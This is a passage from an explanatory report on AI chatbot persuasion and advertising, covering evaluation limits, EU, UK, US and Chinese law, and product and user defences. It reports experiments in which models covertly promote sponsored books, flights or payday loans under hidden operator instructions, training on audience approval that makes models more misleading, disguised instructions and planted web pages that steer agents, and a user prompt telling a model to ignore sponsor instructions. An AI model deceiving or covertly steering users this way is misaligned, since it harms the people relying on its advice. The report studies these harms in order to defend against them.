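The European definition concerns whole populations, but the tests measure single conversations. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only partly address manipulation of groups or societies.

The most obvious gap is that these tests can miss small effects. With about 1,200 people per group, as in the policy experiments, a test can reliably detect a rise in donations of about 4 percentage points but would usually miss a rise of 2 points. If 100 million people had a conversation with that 2-point effect, 2 million of them would act differently. Google's framework includes the scale of a release in the assessment of remaining risk, but only for a model that has already crossed a threshold, which a mildly persuasive model with a billion users might never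 do.

The tests also give the model a goal, so they can miss a slight leaning that it shows without any instruction. Such a leaning could still shift a population's opinions. Human advisers' leanings differ and partly cancel out, but everyone who uses the same model gets much the same leaning. To find it, a developer would have to test the model with its ordinary instructions on hundreds of topics, including ones where nobody suspects a bias.

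Tests of single conversations also leave out imitation and repetition. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) tries to include them by modelling how effects might spread between users and how quickly people recover. In its experiment, appeals to authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect. But the experiment had only 120 participants, far too few to establish that manipulation spreads from one person to another.

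A laboratory conversation can also exaggerate the danger. In the basic income experiment, one open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden argument. A model could fail a test by being too persuasive and still have little influence on the public.

Developers could learn more from a staged release, in which randomly chosen regions get the new model some months before others. This would capture the effects of exposure, repetition and some imitation, but could still miss small shifts. It would also test the model on the public, so developers can't fully measure a population-scale effect before release.

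## Choosing legal limits

Lawmakers therefore have to set limits on mass persuasion without knowing how large its effect will be. They can ban manipulation, require disclosure, restrict who receives an ad, or prohibit unfair treatment of customers. The choice matters largely because it determines what a regulator must prove. Some laws require proof that people probably suffered serious harm, while others require only proof that a label was missing.

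The table lists the main laws as of December 2026. Percentages are shares of a company's worldwide yearly turnover unless it says otherwise.

| Law | What it restricts | Status | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation by AI | Applies since February 2025 | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Undisclosed AI | Applies since August 2026 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
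| EU Digital Services Act | Unlabelled ads and some targeting | Applies; extra duties for ChatGPT from January 2027 | 6% |
| EU political advertising regulation | Unlabelled political ads, targeting without consent | Applies since October 2025 | 6% |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive selling | Applies | In cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
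| EU Digital Fairness Act | The same, plus manipulative online design | Proposal of November 2026 | 6% |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Misleading or aggressive selling | Applies since April 2025 | 10% |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Applies | Usually none for a first violation |

### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulative AI directly. A company breaks it only if four things are true. First, the company has marketed, supplied or used an AI system. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques are meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or do impair it, and lead them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. Fourth, that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably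 likely to.

In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, and regulators have to assess each case separately, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Manipulation can break the EU AI Act even if nobody intended it. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people's feedback rewarded them in training, which is the incentive that Carroll and colleagues described. But a company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that complying with other laws, such as data protection law, can help a company show that it complies with the Act.

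Advertising can persuade people without manipulating them, and the Commission distinguishes the two mainly by whether the advertising is open and respects people's choices. Recommendations based on a user's known preferences, with controls she can change, count as persuasion. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy counts as manipulation. Article 5 prohibits even this only if it is likely to cause significant harm.

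Most mass persuasion would not meet that last condition, so the ban would not cover it. Suppose a chatbot uses a misleading comparison to steer ten million people towards a phone contract that costs €6 a year more than the one they would have picked. Together they lose €60 million a year, but each person's loss is small. The Commission counts the number of people affected as one factor in deciding whether harm is significant. But it also wants the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and wants regulators to read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. On that reading, a large total made up of small losses is not enough to count as significant harm.

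In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, stated in 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. The phone contract might therefore count as unfair under section 5 of the FTC Act even though it probably falls outside Article 5.

Changed opinions are harder to count as harm under Article 5 than lost money. The Commission's guidelines mainly cover physical, psychological and financial harms, and treat damage to society as something that can compound them. Someone who comes to favour a basic income after talking to a chatbot has suffered none of these. So a half-point shift in opinion could decide a referendum without any individual suffering what Article 5 treats as harm.

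A related provision bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same harm condition, but a regulator doesn't have to prove that the AI used a manipulative technique. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are already in financial trouble. The chatbots that recommended payday loans to a desperate user in the tests by Wu and colleagues look rather similar. Promoting such products to people in financial trouble is probably the easiest kind of AI advertising to challenge under Article 5, because each borrower may lose a great deal. Loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation, so a case against a companion chatbot that exploits it would have to rely on the general ban.

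China has considered a ban without the harm condition. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The draft would prohibit using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. That would cover the phone contract, but officials would have to judge which decisions are unreasonable.

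### Disclosure

Under a disclosure law, the regulator doesn't have to prove harm, only that a notice was missing or unclear. The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, although lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one short exception. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark the output in a form that software can detect.

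Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In guidelines it approved in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets this strictly for AI agents. An agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things for someone should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One clear notice at the start is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions.

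These notices cover the AI system and, for agents, the person or organisation the agent acts for, but not who paid for a recommendation. The Commission leaves disclosure of that payment to consumer law.

The duty to label AI-written text also covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, so most advertising copy is exempt, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability may be covered if no person has properly reviewed them. This could affect ads that ChatGPT rewrites automatically. An ad that says "Fresh groceries delivered" needs no label, but it might need one if ChatGPT turned it into a claim about lower carbon emissions and nobody at the grocery company read the new version.

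Older laws on hidden advertising deal with payment. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive always treats it as unfair to promote a product through editorial content without making clear that the seller paid for it, or to hide that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to label each ad and identify who is advertising and who paid. In the United States, the FTC treats an ad as deceptive if it looks like independent advice, and expects people who endorse a product to disclose any payment that would affect how customers judge the endorsement.

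Several American states have added rules of their own:

- **Utah** has the strictest rule on ads in conversation, though only for mental health chatbots. Under a 2025 law, such a chatbot must identify an ad as an ad and disclose the sponsor. The company also can't use what someone types to decide which ads to show them.
- **New York** passed a law in December 2025, with a start date in June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers in their ads. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation.
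- **California** has since 2019 prohibited the use of a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote.

A company can comply fully with laws like these and still sell about as much as it would without them. In the book experiment, most of the chatbot's effect remained even with a warning and visible labels.

### Limits on targeting

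The DSA bans platforms from choosing ads by profiling people they know to be minors, or by profiling anyone using sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. Profiling means automatically evaluating or predicting things about someone from their personal data.

American privacy laws were mostly written for stored records. Kopp (2026) argues in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, that conversational AI can get around them. A system can infer from one message that a girl is worried about her skin, act on the inference and then discard it, leaving no lasting profile to regulate. It can also steer an ad towards teenagers without knowing anybody's age, by showing it to the kind of user who responds. Kopp reports that 64% of American teenagers have used AI chatbots and 30% use them daily.

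Snyder describes another gap in California's privacy law, which treats the contents of someone's mail, emails and texts as sensitive information unless the business is the intended recipient. A chatbot company is arguably the intended recipient of everything its users type.

Most new protections for minors concern safety more than selling. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. China's draft rules required a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion. The FTC came closer to addressing advertising in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from children's engagement. A US Senate bill introduced the next month would ban AI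 companions for minors.

An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Each ad must be labelled as political and show who paid for it and which election or law it concerns. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if they collected the data from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying that the rules were unworkable. This makes persuasion harder to study, because paid and labelled political ads, which researchers could find in a public archive, have largely disappeared from those platforms. The change doesn't remove ordinary posts or chatbots' answers. OpenAI's ban on political ads has the same limitation, since it covers what OpenAI sells to advertisers but not what ChatGPT tells people about politics.

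### Unfair practices

General consumer law is less specific than the AI Act but easier to use. Under the EU directive, a regulator only has to show that a practice could lead the average consumer to a different decision, not that it fooled anybody. The directive also doesn't require significant harm. The Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the choice. A chatbot that praised a sponsored book and described every rival flatly might therefore break the law even if everything it wrote was true.

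On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main reason is enforcement. The Act would apply directly in every EU country, which would let the Commission investigate and fine companies itself in large cross-border cases.

The Act would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes anything that consumer law covers. The Act's ban would apply to every business that sells to consumers online. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers are part of its "interface". If they aren't, the ban wouldn't cover misleading answers, only features around them such as misleading buttons.

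The proposal is weaker on targeting than it might have been. It would extend the DSA's limits on profiling to other businesses, but only where they know "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or where they use sensitive data. They wouldn't have to collect more data to establish a customer's age, which is good for privacy but gives them a reason not to ask. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from the proposal's article on personalised advertising.

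Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of wasted time. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and thinks the proposal still leaves too much for users to do. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the Act would protect people well when AI agents shop for them. The rules probably won't apply before 2028, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions and the rules would apply only a year after the Act entered into force.

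British law is similar to the EU directive, but its enforcement is stronger. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law, and fine it, without going to court.

In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

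### Rights to see the data

Regulators can demand a company's internal records, but most outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. They can ask for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. Since October 2025 they can also apply through a national regulator for internal data. To qualify, they must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure and be studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public debate. The company can object that the request would expose trade secrets.

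The Commission has enforced these rules at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for having an inadequate ad archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

When ChatGPT's extra duties begin in January, researchers should be able to request internal records about ads and answers. But they may not get the most useful evidence, a comparison of answers with advertising switched on and off. Article 40 gives access to data a company already has, so it doesn't clearly let researchers demand a new experiment. The United States has no comparable federal right of access.

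### A labelled sponsored agent

Suppose a jeweller sponsors an agent in ChatGPT. The agent has a clear label, admits to being an AI and recommends the jeweller's rings.

This is legal almost everywhere. In the EU, Article 50 requires a notice that the agent is an AI and, according to the Commission's interpretation, the jeweller's name. Consumer law in the EU, Britain and the United States prohibits the agent from misleading people about the rings. If it promised a resale value that a ring lacks, a regulator with a record of the conversation and evidence of the ring's true value would have a straightforward case.

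These laws allow an agent to be one-sided as long as it is honest. It doesn't have to mention that a shop across the road sells the same ring for less. The laws also don't address the trust that customers carry over from ChatGPT's neutral answers to a sales agent in the same app. One-sidedness seems acceptable when an ordinary shop sells products much like its competitors', because customers expect the staff to favour their own stock. It seems less acceptable if people misunderstand whose side the agent is on.

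### A hidden preference for a partner's product

Now suppose that the chatbot's ordinary answers favour the jeweller because the two companies share revenue, and nobody tells the users.

Consumer law is strongest here. Snyder, whose organisation represents the advertising industry, calls a recommendation of this kind "a distortion of the guidance the user came for". The EU directive, British law and section 5 can all apply to it. A regulator would have to prove the commercial arrangement and show that hiding it could affect customers' choices. It can demand contracts and system prompts, which would help prove the arrangement. The book experiment would help show the effect on choices, since instructions to promote certain books tripled the share of people who chose them. If OpenAI did this, it would also break its public promise that ads don't influence answers, and breaking a promise to customers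 is a standard case of deception.

A customer who sues for damages may find it harder. In many courts she would have to show that the hidden promotion probably caused her purchase. The share of buyers for whom this is true is

(share who buy with promotion − share who buy without it) / share who buy with promotion

This is (61.2 − 20) / 61.2, or 67%, for the chatbot that persuaded openly, 51% for the one told to hide its intentions, and 11% for a top position on the search page. This assumes that the promotion put nobody off. A promotion has to at least double sales before a typical buyer can say that it probably caused her purchase. Only very effective persuasion would be likely to meet that standard, and even then few people would go to court over a $7 book.

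A model's preference for a company or product is harder to regulate when no one has paid for it. Qiu and Mei distinguish three causes that call for different remedies: disclosure when an advertiser has paid, competition law when a platform favours its own products, and better security when outsiders have manipulated the system. A model may also favour a famous jeweller because the jeweller appears often in its training data. In that case no one has hidden a deal, and it is unclear what the company would have to disclose.

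### A company with a favourite policy

In the last case, an AI company wants a law to pass, such as one creating a basic income or a tax break for data centres. It secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for the law whenever the subject comes up.

Most of the laws above don't fit this case. Users know they are talking to an AI, so the company has satisfied the basic rule in Article 50. The AI Act also requires a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest if it is published without human review, but a private answer to one person is hardly a publication. Article 5 applies only if there is significant harm. Consumer law protects the decisions people make as customers, which don't include voting.

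The EU's political advertising regulation fits this case better than its name suggests, because it covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, including campaigns that an organisation runs in-house without paying anyone else. A regulator would have to prove that the company designed the answers for this purpose, and the secret instruction would be excellent evidence. The company could reply that the chatbot's answers are the company's own editorial content, which the regulation exempts unless somebody paid for it. I know of no way to settle that from the text, so the courts would have to decide.

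The DSA will also require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to public debate, and the EU's code of practice calls for its signatories to assess harmful manipulation. These duties concern a company's general precautions, so one slanted answer wouldn't break them.

In the United States, the steering would probably be legal. Federal campaign finance law covers candidates, not policies, and section 5 of the FTC Act covers commerce. The FTC could act only if the company had told customers that its chatbot was politically neutral, since that would be a claim about a product.

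### The free-speech objection

A law against persuasion restricts speech, and American courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. The Supreme Court set out the test for advertising in *Central Hudson* (1980). The government can ban ads that are misleading or promote something illegal. To restrict other ads, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly serve that interest without going further than necessary. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court also let governments require advertisers to state plain, uncontroversial facts. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose paid recommendations would very likely survive both tests.

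In the United States, a restriction on political argument has to serve a compelling interest in the narrowest possible way. Since *Citizens United* in 2010, companies' spending on political speech has had much the same protection as individuals'. Even a law against deception can fail. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-made election content because it restricted too much legitimate speech, including satire.

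Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. That reasoning is less likely to help a government defend limits on a company that tells its chatbot to argue for a law, because the company is plainly trying to express something. Users also have their own right to receive information.

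European courts allow stricter limits. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, partly because of the special power of those media. But the vote was nine to eight, so a similar ban for chatbots would be far from certain to survive a legal challenge.

The most serious worry is that governments would use such laws to police opinion. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the rankings might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and an official who can call it deceptive can pressure any company whose chatbot offends his party. China's draft went further and applied the state's political restrictions on content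 to AI companions.

Supporters of regulation can reply that laws can cover money and instructions instead of opinions. An official can enforce a rule on hidden sponsorship by finding out who paid, without deciding who is right about basic income. Supporters can also point out that leaving the matter to companies doesn't keep powerful people out of it, since whoever writes a popular chatbot's system prompt already influences what millions of users read.

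These are good replies, but they work much better for advertising than for politics. Even a neutral rule allows an official to investigate only his opponents, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. A requirement that chatbots be politically balanced would be worse, because someone would have to define balance on every issue. Requiring companies to disclose any instruction to favour one side would be more defensible. American courts might still object, since a company's position on a disputed law may not be the kind of uncontroversial fact that *Zauderer* covers. Disclosure also would not make the persuasion harmless. In the election experiments, many participants changed their minds even though they knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

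## Choosing product rules and user defences

Companies can change how they build, train and fund their chatbots, and users can change how they ask for advice, without waiting for new laws. Good experiments support some of these measures, while others rest on argument. Each measure also needs a way to tell when it has stopped working, since most users don't notice when a chatbot steers them.

### Keeping payment out of the answer

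The best-supported measure for companies is to withhold information about who has paid from the model that writes an answer, so that it can't tailor the answer to favour a sponsor. In the book experiment, most of the chatbot's effect came from its instructions to persuade, not from the sponsored book's position on the screen.

ChatGPT and some of its competitors already place ads outside the answer, but users can't see whether the underlying software also keeps ads and answers separate. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a design that would be easier to check. The model first writes a complete answer without ads. The system then inserts ready-made ads between the sentences without changing their wording or order. Advertisers bid on broad types of interest, so they don't need to see anyone's question. An auditor could delete the ads and compare the rest with the saved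 original. However, people easily mistake an ad in the middle of advice for advice, so a labelled box below the answer is probably safer.

Separating ads from answers may reduce the company's clicks. *GEM-Bench* (2025) compared models that advertise while they answer with systems that write the answer first and then add the ad. The best answer-first system scored up to 40% higher on accuracy and 63% higher on trust. But in a test that imitated a search engine, the models that advertised while answering had a 6.5% higher click-through rate. Language models judged the results, so these figures are only a rough guide.

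Neutral wording isn't enough if money can influence earlier steps. Qiu and Mei give the example of an agent that chooses between Expedia and Booking.com. The user never sees offers from the site the agent doesn't pick, even if it describes the remaining hotels fairly. A brand preference in the agent's memory could affect every later conversation at no extra cost to the advertiser. The company would have to keep information about payments out of the search tool, the memory and the process that selects outside services.

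If the separation between ads and answers failed, advertisers' products would appear in answers more often with advertising switched on than with it off. Customer surveys would be much less likely to reveal this. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people who don't notice that they are being steered have no reason to lose trust.

### Refusing hidden instructions

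An AI company that lets other businesses build on its model could train the model to refuse instructions to deceive users. The rule should target concealment. A jeweller's AI assistant may reasonably recommend the jeweller's rings, but it should not claim to be independent while doing so.

Models can learn to refuse, but a model that refuses on one subject may not refuse on another. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused when told to argue for a conspiracy theory. But Salvi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and four other models to promote books covertly, and found no significant differences between the models.

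Operators could also disguise the instruction. "Our editors rate these books highest" would have much the same effect as "promote these books", and the model would have no way to detect that the claim was false. The rule also doesn't restrain the AI company, which controls the training. A developer can look for failures by giving each new version of the model a set of covert instructions, some of them disguised, and counting how often it follows them.

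### Requiring accurate claims

The experiments by Costello and colleagues are also the best test of an accuracy rule. In them, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. One person went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

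In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its checked claims that were plainly false fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. When the model argued against conspiracy theories, the instruction made little difference. Belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 points without it.

This partly answers whether a chatbot restricted to true claims would be just as persuasive, which the earlier political experiments left open. Apparently it would be just as persuasive when the facts support its position, but much less persuasive when they don't. The experiments being compared recruited their participants separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

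The rule would help less with shopping, because the chatbots in the book experiment rarely lied and seem to have persuaded people largely by describing the other books unenthusiastically. To prevent that, a company would also have to require its chatbot to give the same kinds of facts, at similar length, about every product.

The company could detect failures by checking a random sample of claims. It shouldn't rely on users' ratings, because people gave the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories higher ratings for informativeness and argument strength than the one that argued against them.

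### Limiting what training rewards

A model may follow an instruction to be truthful less closely if training rewards it for persuading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose one message from each pair, and training made the models more likely to write like the chosen messages. The models were told to stay truthful throughout.

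The best-documented result for one of them, a version of Llama, concerns sales pitches. Its new pitches beat its old ones about 56% of the time, both with the simulated audience and in 925 choices by real people. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The share of social media posts containing disinformation changed more, rising from 1.7% to 4.8% for the other model, Qwen, and falling from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

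The increase for sales is small, but it would mean about 3,000 more misleading pitches in every million. A company that checked a hundred pitches would almost certainly miss the change.

The obvious rule is to exclude clicks, purchases and changed opinions from the rewards used to train the model that writes answers. The company could still use clicks to choose which labelled ad goes in the box. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a working service, and it wouldn't completely remove the incentive to persuade, because people may also give high ratings to answers that have persuaded them. If the rule failed, successive versions of the model would make more false claims, or recommend advertisers' products more often, when answering the same questions.

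### Logs and ad-free plans

Opening logs to auditors lets outsiders check the other measures, but it doesn't stop persuasion directly, and there is little evidence on whether the prospect of an audit makes companies behave better. The logs should record the system prompts, search results, outside services and stored memories that shaped each answer. Because they also contain private conversations, the company would have to remove personal details or let auditors work only on its own computers. If rerunning the recorded inputs gave clearly different answers, the logs would be incomplete or wrong.

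An ad-free plan removes one motive for steering subscribers, but not others. The chatbot's provider can still favour its own products, and outsiders can still plant pages for the chatbot to find. It would be a warning sign if the chatbot's answers to subscribers became more favourable to companies after those companies started advertising on the free plan.

Few people seem willing to pay for ad-free AI. Johnson (2026), in *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning*, reports that 8% of American adults would pay monthly for it, while 40% would choose a free service with ads. If 8% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users each paid an extra $25 a year, they would replace $2 billion of advertising revenue. This estimate holds only if people in much poorer countries are as willing to pay as Americans, and if subscribers would accept paying to remove everyone else's ads.

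Ad-free plans are a reasonable choice for an individual but a poor way to protect a population, because subscribers mostly remove only their own ads. The people who still see ads are mainly those who can't or won't pay more and don't want the smaller message allowance that comes with turning ads off.

### Asking for a comparison table

The easiest defence for users is to ask a better question. In May 2026, Maier and colleagues tested four additions to a user's message, each at most thirty tokens long. They used the flight-booking test, in which the operator hints that the assistant should favour certain airlines. The table shows the share of replies that recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight.

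| Addition to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

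Asking for a table worked on all twelve models, although IBM's small Granite model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. It also worked better than an instruction from the operator. When the researchers told GPT-4o in its system prompt to consider only the customer's interests, the share of replies recommending the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26%. When the user asked for a table, none of 100 replies recommended it.

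The table may not be the only reason the request worked. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which was nearly as effective by itself on the open models. Since the sponsored flight always cost more, choosing by price ruled it out. The request might help much less with two novels at the same price. The models also had only two flights to list, whereas a real assistant could leave the best one out of its table. A user can check for this by looking in the table for a suitable product she already knows about.

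A comparison table is also the wrong remedy when the whole category of product is harmful. In the payday-loan test, the open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies and the OpenAI models in all 200, by the team's broad count. The researchers did not try the four additions in this test. But a table comparing payday lenders is little help to someone who shouldn't take out a payday loan, and they may not think to ask for a comparison.

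The company therefore has to provide the protection. This is possible, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders in Wu and colleagues' original test.

### Warning people in advance

Users can also prepare for a false claim by reading a refutation before they see the claim, which psychologists call prebunking. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 American presidential election. After the election, 4,385 of them answered a second survey.

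The rumours were about either non-citizens voting or dead people being on the voter rolls. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive a refutation or neutral material on another election topic. GPT-4o produced both, and people either read the material as an article or discussed it with a chatbot. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the refutation lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points after the election. It also initially lowered belief in rumours on the other topic, which it did not mention, by 0.48 points. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points, but after the vote the researchers could no longer distinguish the gain from zero.

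Plain-text articles did about as well as the chatbot on rumour belief, which suggests that a conversation may not be worth the extra cost. But only 624 people were assigned to the articles. A rough calculation from the published standard error gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the articles' effect, as large as the overall effect, so the chatbot could be considerably better or worse than the articles. Almost a third of the people assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages, which probably weakened its results.

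The overall effect of prebunking is about 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 for an average persuasive conversation in the British experiments. The rumours also came from articles, which can't respond to a reader's objections, so the study doesn't show that prebunking protects people from a persuasive chatbot. Prebunking suits elections because the same rumours return every few years. A sponsored thriller contains no false claim to refute, and in the book experiment a general warning about promotion left most of the promotion's effect in place. To check whether a prebunking campaign still works, its organisers would have to keep showing it to only a random part of the audience, then compare the beliefs of people who did and didn't see it after both groups encounter the rumour.

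### A second assistant, or a rival one

A corrective AI conversation can reverse the effect of a misleading one. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and gave them another AI conversation that corrected its false claims. Average belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The person who had been 99% confident about the aircraft ended at 10%.

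An ordinary user doesn't get that notice, so she may never seek the correction. The same tricks can also work on the second assistant. Qiu and Mei cite research in which AI shopping agents favoured products in certain positions and changed their choices when sellers rewrote the descriptions. In another study they cite, manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a product.

Suppose each of two assistants makes a bad recommendation on 10% of questions. Both will be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong on nearly 10% if the errors come from the same planted web page. Researchers could measure this overlap by planting a harmless false claim on a test page and counting how often both assistants repeat it.

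Disagreement between the two assistants is also weak evidence of bias, because ChatGPT's answers vary a great deal when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A user will probably learn more by asking the second assistant the original question without showing it the first one's answer, then asking it for reasons not to buy the product the first one recommended.

Competition between assistants could help even if none of them is fully on the user's side. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a user can do as well with several differently biased models as with one perfectly loyal model, provided that their biases roughly average out to her interests. If three assistants each favour a different jeweller, she can play them off against each other. This won't work if the same jeweller pays all three, or if all three earn more when she spends more.

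Competition also depends on customers noticing which assistant treats them badly, so it should work fairly well for things they can see, such as the number of ads. It may make hidden steering worse, because several of the models that El and Zou trained to compete for an audience's approval became more misleading. If audits kept finding steering in popular assistants that were not losing customers, competition would not be providing much protection.

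### Safeguards for a shopping assistant

Suppose a large online shop has an assistant that shows five products at a time, one of them sponsored. The shop could reasonably combine these measures:

- The model that searches and writes doesn't know which product is sponsored. Separate software adds the label and moves that product to first place.
- The assistant shows the same facts about all five products in a table before recommending one, so customers don't have to know to ask.
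- The shop doesn't reward the model for sales of sponsored products, and it refuses ads for products such as payday loans.
- The shop checks a sample of the assistant's claims and keeps logs for auditors.

A second assistant would add cost and might repeat the first one's mistakes. General warnings have too little support to rely on.

The target is for customers to choose sponsored products no more often than they would under neutral placement. In the book experiment, the share choosing sponsored products under neutral placement was 26.8%, compared with 20% for no influence at all. A shop that sells the first position can't promise 20%, but it can promise that the assistant's words won't add to the position's effect.

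To test this, the shop would randomly assign each customer to the ordinary assistant or to a neutral version with the same ads in the same position but only fixed catalogue descriptions. It would then compare how often buyers in each group choose the sponsored product. No test can prove that the difference is exactly zero, so the shop must set a tolerance beforehand, say 2 percentage points. The number of buyers it needs in each group is roughly

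n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the share who choose the sponsored product under neutral placement and m is the tolerance. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing an assistant that is 2 points too high to 5%. The 0.84 gives an assistant with no extra effect an 80% chance of passing. If p is 26.8%, the shop needs about 6,100 buyers per group. With 400 per group, as in the book experiment, it could only rule out a difference of about 8 points.

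The assistant passes if the top of the estimated range for the difference is below 2 percentage points. Suppose 26.8% of buyers choose the sponsored product in the neutral group and 27.3% with the ordinary assistant. The range reaches 1.8 points, so the assistant passes. If the second figure is 28.0%, the range reaches 2.5 points and the assistant fails. The difference is still not statistically significant, so a company that reported only significance would have called this result a success.

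The assistant may also change who buys anything, which would make the two groups of buyers hard to compare. Counting everyone who starts a conversation is safer. If a tenth of them buy something, the equivalent tolerance is 0.2 points and the test needs about 81,000 people per group. A large shop could manage that, but a small one would have to accept a looser tolerance.

An average can hide unequal treatment, so the shop should also compare richer and poorer customers, whom many models treated differently in the flight tests. It should check the ban on harmful products separately, by sending the assistant requests from invented customers in financial trouble, with a target of zero recommendations for those products. The main test covers only products that someone has paid to promote, so it would miss a seller who steers the assistant by rewriting a product page. To catch that, the shop could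 replace a random share of sellers' descriptions with plain ones and see whether the assistant's recommendations change.
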